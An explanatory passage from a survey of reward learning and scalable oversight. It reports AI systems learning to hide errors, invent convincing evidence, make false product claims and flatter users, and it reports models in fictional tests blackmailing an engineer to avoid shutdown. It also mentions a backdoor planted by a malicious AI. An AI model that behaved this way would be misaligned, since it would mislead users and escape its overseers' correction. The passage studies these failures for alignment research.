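The most cautious rule also conflicts with the repair for the desk robot. After one bad day, the owner believes the new layout is worth 0. Because θ includes beliefs, that version of the owner would rate another trial as worse than doing nothing. The rule would therefore forbid the trial, and the owner would never discover the better layout. The owner could avoid this by agreeing in advance to occasional trials, knowing that first impressions can be wrong. But that is a preference about how one's own mind may change, which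 Carroll and colleagues acknowledge their model cannot express directly.

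## When does a teacher approve the wrong behaviour?

Teachers with settled preferences can still approve the wrong behaviour if they misjudge what happened. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's comparisons to teach a simulated robot to grasp an object. Instead, the robot learned to place its gripper in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp because people could not judge the distance between them from the camera's position. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

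These teachers knew what a grasp was, and their choices were reasonable given the video. But training rewards whatever looks good to the teacher, and this matches what is good only if the teacher sees enough of the behaviour and understands it.

### Rewarding appearances

Suppose an owner trains a robot to clean a room and looks at the room afterwards. One policy cleans the room, which works 70% of the time and otherwise leaves a visible mess. Another pushes everything under the bed, which always makes the room look clean. A clean room is worth 1 and a messy one 0.

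| Policy | Average score by appearance | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans the room | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hides the mess | 1.0 | 0 |

Whenever the two rooms look different, the one with the hidden mess looks better. So an owner who compares the visible results correctly every time still teaches the robot to hide the mess, and more comparisons only make the robot more certain of the wrong ranking.

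If the owner looks under the bed on a share c of the runs, hiding scores 1 − c, so cleaning scores higher once c is above 30%. The worse the robot is at a task, the more it gains by hiding failures, and the more runs the owner has to check. If the job were harder and real cleaning worked only 40% of the time, the owner would have to check more than 60% of the runs.

### Hiding failures and showing off successes

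The general theory of this problem comes from Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the teacher sees only some observations o of what the system did. From these, the teacher forms a belief B(s | o), which is the probability that the full sequence of events was s, and judges the behaviour by its expected return:

apparent return = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

G(s) is the true return of the sequence s, and the sum covers every sequence the teacher considers possible. The model assumes that teachers make only random errors when they compare apparent returns. If the same events always produce the same observations, ordinary reward learning with unlimited comparisons recovers the apparent return, so it favours the policy that looks best to the teacher.

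The gap between appearance and reality has two parts:

average apparent return = average true return + overestimation − underestimation

If training replaces the best policy with one that looks better to the teacher but is worse, the apparent return has gone up and the true return has gone down, so overestimation must have risen or underestimation must have fallen. Lang and colleagues call the first result *deceptive inflation*, because the behaviour looks better than it is. They call the second *overjustification*, because the system gives up some real value to convince the teacher that it is doing good work. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

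In one example, an assistant installs software while the teacher sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. When the log is empty, the teacher can't tell whether an installation failed silently or the assistant never attempted it. A teacher who assumes the assistant never attempted it will prefer the empty log to an error message, and so teach the assistant to hide errors.

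A suspicious teacher causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves the log empty by default, while a failed one leaves an error message. The assistant can also install with a detailed log, or skip the installation, which leaves the log empty too. Suppose the installation succeeds 80% of the time. A success is worth 10, or 8 with the detailed log because the teacher finds it tedious to read. A failure is worth −5, and skipping is worth 0. The table compares a trusting teacher, who thinks an empty log means success with 90% probability, and a suspicious one, who thinks the probability is 10%.

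| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the trusting teacher | Value to the suspicious teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with the default log | 7 | 6.2 | −0.2 |
| Installs with the detailed log | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The trusting teacher trains the assistant to skip the work, while the suspicious one trains it to produce tedious logs. Doing the work with the default log is the best option, but it never looks best to the teacher at any level of trust, because skipping the work leaves the same empty log without the risk of an error. In the simulations by Lang and colleagues, systems trained at these two levels of trust made the same choices.

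A teacher who knew exactly which policy they were judging, and reasoned perfectly about it, would avoid these mistakes. For example, if an assistant always skips the work, the teacher would know that its empty log means nothing is installed. Lang and colleagues consider such a teacher unrealistic.

### Modelling what the teacher believes

If a system had an accurate model of what its teacher believed, it could interpret praise as approval of what the teacher thought had happened. If the teacher approved of a gripper in front of a ball, the system would then count that in favour of grasping the ball. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated versions of the software examples in which ordinary training had failed. The system learned the best behaviour in three of them, though they attribute one of these successes to luck.

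In the fourth case, the system still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors, so the teacher's choices revealed only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward function that gives a very high value to success with the command and a low value to success without it fits those choices equally well.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when the approach recovers the teacher's goal. They describe behaviour by the features that the teacher cares about:

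true return = sum of (weight × actual amount of the feature)  
feedback = sum of (weight × amount that the teacher believes is there)

The system knows both amounts for each feature and has to infer the weights. In one of their examples, a teacher reviews computer programs and cares about security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the program is valid. Suppose that being valid is worth 4 and a security flaw −10. A valid program with a security flaw that the teacher misses gets a 4. If the teacher has never noticed a security flaw in any program, their feedback fits any weight for these flaws, even a positive one, and the system might learn to add them.

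Now suppose the teacher sees a second valid program, notices its flaw and gives it −6. The system can infer that a flaw is worth −6 − 4 = −10. It can then work out that the first program also deserves −6, although the teacher still approves of it.

Lang and Forré call a model of the teacher's beliefs *complete* if, together with the feedback, it leaves only one possible true return for every behaviour. This usually requires the teacher to have seen, or thought they saw, a wide enough variety of features. A broader, inexact model also works if it can represent every combination of goal and feedback that the true model allows, and is still complete. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tested this.

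The approach helps when a teacher notices some flaws and misses others, but the system still needs information showing that the first program has a flaw and that the teacher missed it. If the teacher never notices a certain kind of flaw, and the system has no other information about how they value it, no amount of feedback on programs will reveal that they would object to it.

### Tests with human judges

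The theory shows that training can favour misleading behaviour, but not how often this happens in practice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small language models. One answered questions about long stories, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

For the stories, the researchers trained the model with two reward models. One predicted how people had judged arguments about similar questions, and the other predicted general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

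The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, with bonuses for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes per question and access to the story, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Each task used 250 questions.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
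|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The story model had already invented evidence before training, but after training its inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed all the tests the students wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people much less often.

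The results for the stories have a serious weakness. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) shows from the code that the reward models never saw the story, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The language model saw only a short extract, which in roughly 87% of cases had too little information to find the answer. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

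Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld most of the story again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They reran only one of the three cases and did not repeat the tests with human judges. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

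The original experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. It still illustrates the problem of the hidden mess. The reward models could not check an argument against the story, and training produced arguments that sounded better without being more accurate.

Later experiments avoid this weakness but use simulated customers. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained an AI shopping assistant that knew the features of three products. The customer, played by another language model, asked for a feature such as an 8K screen, chose a product and compared the service with that in another conversation. Buying nothing was worth 0, buying a product without the feature −1, and buying the cheapest suitable product 1. When customers gave feedback straight after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction, but the true value of their choices fell below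 0. When they saw a simulation of how the purchase turned out before giving feedback, both satisfaction and true value rose.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues measured what assistants trained on immediate satisfaction told their customers. Before training, one assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the desired feature in 12% of cases where it had information to the contrary. After training, it did so in 68%. When it had no information about the feature, the figure rose from 21% to 85%. The researchers also estimated how probable the model itself considered each claim, and concluded that training had weakened the link between its claims and the facts more than it had confused the model about the facts. These were small, older models, and the training rewarded only satisfaction, so a commercial assistant with several reward signals might change much less.

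### Confidence and agreement

People can be swayed by how an answer sounds even when they have all the information they need. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group to rate the overall quality of AI-written texts and another to mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

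The researchers then instructed the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the texts for factual errors themselves. Raters missed some of these errors, and missed more of them in the assertive texts. Assertiveness correlated with the quality score at 0.68, and complex language at 0.53. Better answers may also sound more confident, so these correlations do not show that raters reward confidence for its own sake. The missed errors are stronger evidence, because the raters' judgements differed from a separate check of the same texts.

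Agreement has a similar effect. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI system's reply. Those who read a sycophantic reply, which took their side, rated its quality 0.63 points higher than those who read a less agreeable one. They were also 2.08 points more convinced that they were right and 1.34 points less willing to repair the relationship. A system trained on these quality ratings would learn to take people's side, even when this harms their relationships.

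The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how users can approve the wrong behaviour. Their ratings had helped to train the model, which flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". It later wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

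OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The new model did well on automatic evaluations, but none of those used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model in a trial and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The company later said this was the wrong call. The trial was a weak check on the training because both relied on what users liked.

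OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so this was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. It also said that the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Random and systematic mistakes

More data can correct teachers' mistakes only if the mistakes are random. Ratings can be very noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that identical content received ratings across the entire scale in one collection. But if careless raters choose a true answer over a false one only 60% of the time, the false answer has a 17% chance of being ahead after ten comparisons and almost no chance after 1,000.

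Now suppose raters choose the false answer 60% of the time because it agrees with what the user already believes. In ten comparisons, the true answer might still win more often by chance, but from 1,000 the reward model will reliably learn to prefer the false one.

Training then amplifies it, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. In the standard theory, training favours answers with high rewards but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If there are only two possible answers, the result is

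new odds = old odds × exp(k × reward gap)

Here the odds are the model's odds of giving the agreeable answer, the reward gap is that answer's reward minus the true answer's, and k measures how strongly training optimizes for the reward. If the teacher prefers the agreeable answer 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so each increase of 1 in k multiplies the odds by 1.5. The table shows the effect on a model that initially agrees with a false belief 30% of the time.

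| Strength of training (k) | Agrees, if 60% of ratings favour agreement | Agrees, if 60% of ratings favour the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

Strong training teaches a model the right behaviour even from careless ratings, as long as they are right on average. If equally careless ratings slightly favour the agreeable answer instead, the same training produces a model that almost always agrees with the user. If the model never gives the agreeable answer before training, the odds of that answer start at 0 and training can't raise them.

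Shapira and colleagues tested how common such biases are, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeable replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where agreeable replies had the higher average score, and less sycophantic on the others.

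Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes matter most when people rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT's users do, but they have not tested this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a shift in the rater's state can bias a reward model in a similar way.

Developers can find random mistakes by asking raters the same question twice, but this won't catch a rater who always prefers the more confident answer. Developers can correct for some systematic mistakes. If raters tend to choose whichever answer they see first, for example, showing the answers in random order turns this bias into noise. Shuffling won't remove a preference for answers that agree with the user, because the agreement is part of the answer. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty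 from the reward when a model endorses a user's false belief. This requires a detector for both false beliefs and endorsements of them, and they warn that training may exploit the detector's systematic errors.

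## Does a correction carry over to cases the teacher never judged?

Suppose a desk's owner compares 500 pairs of clips of a robot tidying the desk, sees everything that matters, and always picks the better clip. The robot can still learn the wrong lesson, because the reward model also has to score behaviour the owner never judged.

In these clips the robot puts away mugs, pens and loose papers, and the better clip is always the one that ends with fewer things on the desk. A reward model that just counts the objects left on the desk fits all 500 answers, and so does one that distinguishes clutter from the things the owner uses. The two models score removing the laptop differently, but the robot never does that in the clips. A robot that learns to maximise the first model's score will eventually remove the laptop, since an empty desk scores highest.

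This problem is milder in most machine learning systems. A program that learns to recognise cats in photographs usually processes similar photographs afterwards. But when a policy trains on a reward model's scores, the training changes the behaviour that the reward model has to score, and it favours whatever the reward model overrates.

### A rare error and a thorough search

Suppose the reward model is right about 999 of every 1,000 things the robot might do, but gives the top score to the remaining one, which is throwing the laptop in the bin. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates n attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that the robot picks the bin is the chance that it comes up at least once in n attempts:

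1 − 0.999ⁿ

Suppose also that binning the laptop is worth 0 and the values of the other behaviours are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If none of the n attempts involves the bin, the best one is worth n / (n + 1) on average. The average true value of the robot's choice is therefore 0.999ⁿ × n / (n + 1).

| Attempts to choose from | Chance of binning the laptop | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
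| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

Choosing from a few attempts helps a lot, but choosing from 1,000 is worse than not choosing at all. The score the reward model assigns keeps rising as the number of attempts grows. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem, because only about 0.2% of randomly chosen pairs include the bin.

### When a small error guarantees good behaviour

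Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when an accurate reward model is certain to produce a good policy. They compare two quantities:

error = average of |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)| over D, divided by the range of r  
regret = (best return − return of π̂) / (best return − worst return)

Here r is the true reward function, r̂ is the reward model, and D is the distribution of situations s and actions a in the training data. π̂ is the policy that maximises r̂. Its regret ranges from 0, for the best possible policy, to 1, for the worst. D is safe for an error limit ε and a regret limit L if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a regret below L.

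They proved that if the training data D includes every possible action in every situation, however rarely, some error limit ε is small enough to make it safe. With an error that small, the reward model can't rank a bad policy first. But how small ε must be depends on the rarest case in the data. Suppose a robot makes a single choice from a list of behaviours worth between 0 and 1, and the rarest makes up 1 in 1,000 of the training data. Overrating that behaviour by 0.5 adds only 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 to the error, so the error has to be below 0.0005 to rule out a regret of 0.5. If the rarest behaviour makes up one in a million, the error has to be 1,000 times smaller. Realistic tasks have so many possible situations that some must be extremely rare, so training a reward model to the necessary accuracy could take too long to be feasible.

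Developers are more likely to accept some fixed error. Fluri and colleagues proved that the training data are then unsafe if they contain too little of some bad policy's behaviour. A reward model could be right about everything else and still rate that policy highest. Their example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Its reward model learns to score refusals highly and instructions poorly, but the training data contain almost no instructions in which a cat emoji replaces every space. The reward model could score those highly with almost no effect on its average error, and the chatbot could learn to write them.

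Sometimes no way of collecting data would be safe. Suppose the error limit is 0.001 and there are more than 1,000 styles of writing a harmful answer. No matter how developers collect the data, at least one style must make up less than 0.001 of the data.

Developers often penalise a system for moving too far from its original behaviour, but Fluri and colleagues proved that similar failures can still happen with this penalty. All these results concern the worst case. They show that a bad reward model could fit the data, but not that training is likely to produce one. Neural networks often do much better than the worst case. Fluri and colleagues call their results weak evidence that basic alignment methods are not yet mature enough for high-stakes uses.

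### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means pushing a reward model's score so high that true quality falls, as in the table above. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in language models. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the teacher and treated its scores as the truth, which made its comparisons correct by definition. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models' scores.

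They measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's with a quantity called the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for a choice from 1,000 answers. If d is its square root, the true score followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)  
reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α reflects how fast the answers improve at first, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors lower the true score later. With best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

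Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better answers and less overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons did not.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the data, a reward model may learn that length is good in itself, and training will lengthen the answers past the point where it helps. Penalising the system for moving away from its original behaviour had the same effect as stopping the training early, limiting the fall without raising the peak before it.

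These were small models by today's standards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger AI teacher, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers to choose from. They also proved a limit on how much the true score can improve:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the standard deviation of the answers' quality, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. At best, a system can identify the best relevant answer among those, and the best of a growing sample improves very slowly. If every answer is relevant and K is large, 1,000 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million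 allow 5.4.

In the experiments, each reward model's best improvement grew roughly with the square root of ln M, as the theory predicts. This curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation, compared with 48% to 57% for a straight line. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should increase K in step with ln(pM). A lower K wastes some of what the reward model learned from the comparisons, while a higher one risks overoptimisation.

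The theory assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another, but real reward models learn general patterns. The experiments also used an AI teacher and selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model. The law still needs testing with human judgements and with policies that are updated by training.

### Why teachers have to keep judging

More comparisons of the same kind are an inefficient way to find a rare error. The owner has a 1% chance of seeing the laptop go in the bin if they watch ten random attempts at tidying, but is almost certain to see it if they watch the highest-scoring attempt from each of ten rounds of 1,000. The trained system's behaviour is therefore one of the best places to look for the reward model's mistakes.

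In one version of a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, the reward model learned only from comparisons collected at the beginning of training, so the teacher never judged the behavior the system developed later. The comparisons came from a simulated teacher that made no mistakes. Yet in Pong, a table-tennis game, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

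The early clips probably showed many missed balls but few winning shots, so the reward model learned only half of the goal. A teacher who was still judging clips could have started to prefer those in which the system won a point. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout the learning process. On the Atari games, they also trained the reward model for a while before training the policy, so that the policy was less likely to learn bad behavior it could not unlearn.

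Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate how much fresh feedback should help. If developers split the training into k rounds and fit a new reward model before each one, the final score should rise by

β × d × ln k

By this formula, going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. The estimate assumes α and β stay the same across rounds. It must fail at some point, because otherwise adding rounds would raise the score without limit.

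*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this approach on a simulated benchmark. Overoptimisation tended to decrease over the rounds as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but each round brought a smaller improvement. Restarting each round from the original language model was reliable but limited how much the system could improve. Other ways of starting a round often failed to undo early overoptimisation.

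### Asking about behaviour before it happens

Fresh comparisons reveal a mistake only after the system has made it, which is fine in Pong but not when a real laptop is at stake. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method called ReQueST that asks the teacher about imagined behaviour instead. It works in four steps:

1. The system explores without a teacher, and neural networks learn from the recordings to predict what each action leads to.
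2. An algorithm uses these predictions to construct imaginary sequences of behaviour.
3. The teacher labels each step of these sequences as good, neutral or unsafe, and a group of reward models learns from the labels. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the teacher is satisfied with the models' predictions.
4. The system starts to act, choosing actions that the reward models score highly.

The algorithm looks for four kinds of behaviour. The first is sequences on which the reward models disagree, like the pairs of clips in the 2017 experiments. The second is sequences with the highest predicted reward. With a robot that counts objects, this search would show the owner an empty desk and a laptop in the bin. The third is sequences with the lowest predicted reward, to check that the models detect danger. The fourth is sequences that differ as much as possible from those already judged.

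An algorithm that only looked for informative sequences might produce scenes that could never happen or that make no sense to a person. Reddy and colleagues therefore have it maximise

J(τ) + λ × ln p(τ)

where J(τ) measures how well the sequence τ serves one of the four purposes, and p(τ) is how probable the sequence is according to what the system learned while exploring. A higher λ makes the scenes more realistic but less unusual.

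In a simple navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe location, and the resulting system never entered one. The methods it was compared with learned about none of them, and their systems failed 75% of the time. In new environments with different starting points, ReQueST performed at least twice as well as the other methods.

But the teachers in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't show whether people can judge imaginary scenes reliably. The system also has to learn how the world works before it can generate those scenes. Reddy and colleagues had it learn by acting at random, which would be dangerous for many real robots, though they suggest using recordings of safe expert behaviour instead. If these recordings never show what happens to a laptop in a bin, the scene the system generates may be wrong.

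### Do language models learn the general lesson?

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. For example, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that the main cause in Anthropic's own models was a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, and the good behaviour in those conversations did not carry over to the dilemmas, where the model acted on its own using tools such as email.

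The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas. The researchers took an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system resisted a temptation much like the ones in the test. They also tried examples in which the AI system explained its ethical reasons, and conversations in which it advised a person who faced a dilemma. The table shows how often each version misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of dilemma. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

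| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them and giving good reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising people on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the first dataset showed the right behaviour, yet training on it helped only a little. Examples that gave good reasons for the behaviour worked much better. The advice examples worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas and used 1/28 as much text, although they were much less like the test.

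Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model that had learned from advice did best on these audits overall. The training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, also included dilemmas like those in the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

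The quality of the advice mattered as well as its subject. Claude wrote the answers and revised them to fit its written constitution. Without the revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations also helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

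These results suggest that a correction carries over better to new cases when it comes with a reason, but the researchers don't fully understand why their methods work. They also tested these methods mainly on small and medium-sized models from one company.

How a correction carries over also depends on what the model learned before it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. Like the 500 comparisons of desks, the alignment training was compatible with more than one goal, and the earlier documents influenced which one each model learned.

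*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. In this study, AI agents devised training methods for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which probably discouraged narrow fixes. But all ten problems already had good tests, so the study does not show that training prevents problems nobody has thought to test for.

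Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, was less optimistic in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team now studies generalisation directly, partly to predict how a given kind of training will affect a model before it encounters untested situations.

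## Can teachers be helped to judge work beyond their own ability?

A teacher who keeps judging a system's new behaviour can catch lessons that did not carry over, but only while the teacher can still tell good work from bad. For example, an owner who can't read code gains nothing from watching a robot write more programs. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge work they could not judge reliably alone. Most of these methods use AI systems as helpers, and most assume that judging work is easier than producing it.

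### Is judging easier than doing?

Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, argued for this idea in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Most computer scientists also believe that for a large class of mathematical problems, checking a solution is much quicker than finding one.

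Leike's most specific figures come from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. A paper there typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four three-hour reviews take 12 hours in total. Yet reviewing committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting the highest-rated papers 94% of the time.

The 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of them. Agreement also doesn't mean the committees were right, since reviewers can make the same mistake. Leike leaves open whether NeurIPS papers advance science, and applies the figures only to the task of writing a paper that the conference accepts.

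He also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether someone has forged it. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't check what is in a pill without a laboratory, and poor products are often widespread. If a program might be dangerous to run, rewriting it could be easier than finding a flaw that someone has hidden in it. Leike's example is a malicious AI system that plants a backdoor in another model by controlling the random numbers used to train that model. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick would miss it.

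Critics answer that judging work can be hard even when it is easier than producing it. The reviewers' 12 hours do not include the years they spent learning what can go wrong in a paper. Similarly, cryptographers had to discover many kinds of attack before they could recognise a strong cipher, and that probably took more work than designing one.

A persuasive idea can also mislead a whole profession. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that 19th-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence. Physicists abandoned it only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A teacher who must approve or reject an answer today can't wait for such a correction.

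### A proof, an essay and a research plan

The idea holds best for a mathematical proof in a formal language, because a program can check every step. The teacher doesn't have to understand the proof, but does have to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. Proofs in ordinary prose are less safe. The main theorem of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) originally contained an error caused by a faulty definition. Three of the paper's six authors later found and fixed the error.

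No program can settle whether an essay is good, but most readers can tell a clear one from a muddled one. Bowkis and colleagues therefore class writing as a task that people can supervise even though it lacks clear criteria. Their view is more convincing for style and structure than for facts, since raters tend to miss errors in texts that sound confident.

A research plan is much harder to judge. An experienced reader can spot a missing control group, but whether the results will answer the question depends on things nobody knows yet, and experts often disagree. The finished research may also not show how it was done. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI social scientist that calculates hundreds of statistics for different groups and then analyses the most surprising one. A reader who sees only that statistic can't tell that it may be a fluke.

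### Critiques that point out flaws

The simplest aid is a second opinion:

1. An AI system produces an answer.
2. Another system, or another copy of the same one, lists possible flaws and shows where they are.
3. The teacher checks each alleged flaw and then judges the answer.

With a critic, the teacher can confirm flaws instead of finding them, which is easier. The owner who can't read code can still open a folder to check the critic's report that it is empty. But the teacher must be able to tell without help whether an alleged flaw is real, and decide how much it matters.

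In a 2022 OpenAI study, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries of texts when they were also shown AI-written critiques (described in *FindTheFlaws*, 2025). Leike considered this result surprisingly strong, because the model was not better than people at the task and the task was not hard for them. He suggested that this might be because the raters weren't very careful. The study therefore shows that critiques can make people more thorough, but not that critiques can help them judge work beyond their own ability.

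A critic may also fail to mention flaws that it can detect. Leike's team compared how well models recognised flawed answers with how well they described the flaws. The gap was small, but it did not shrink with model size.

If a critique is hard to judge, someone can criticise the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this on mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. An AI model answered 46% of them correctly, and people working alone did worse. People who criticised the model's answers reached 53%, and people who judged those critiques reached 56%. This suggests that people can correct a system that outperforms them, although they still got 44% wrong.

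Help does not always improve judgement. In experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), AI assistance stopped helping raters once they had improved with practice. A small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that a detailed critique can also influence which problems people look for. A teacher who checks ten alleged flaws may feel that the review is complete and not look for others.

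### Debate between two systems

A critic can mislead the teacher too, so in 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a judge. The systems defend different answers to the same question over several rounds, reading each other's earlier arguments. The judge then picks a winner, which receives the reward. If refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, the honest side should usually win, and training should make the systems more honest.

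Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which judges did worse with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In the study with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

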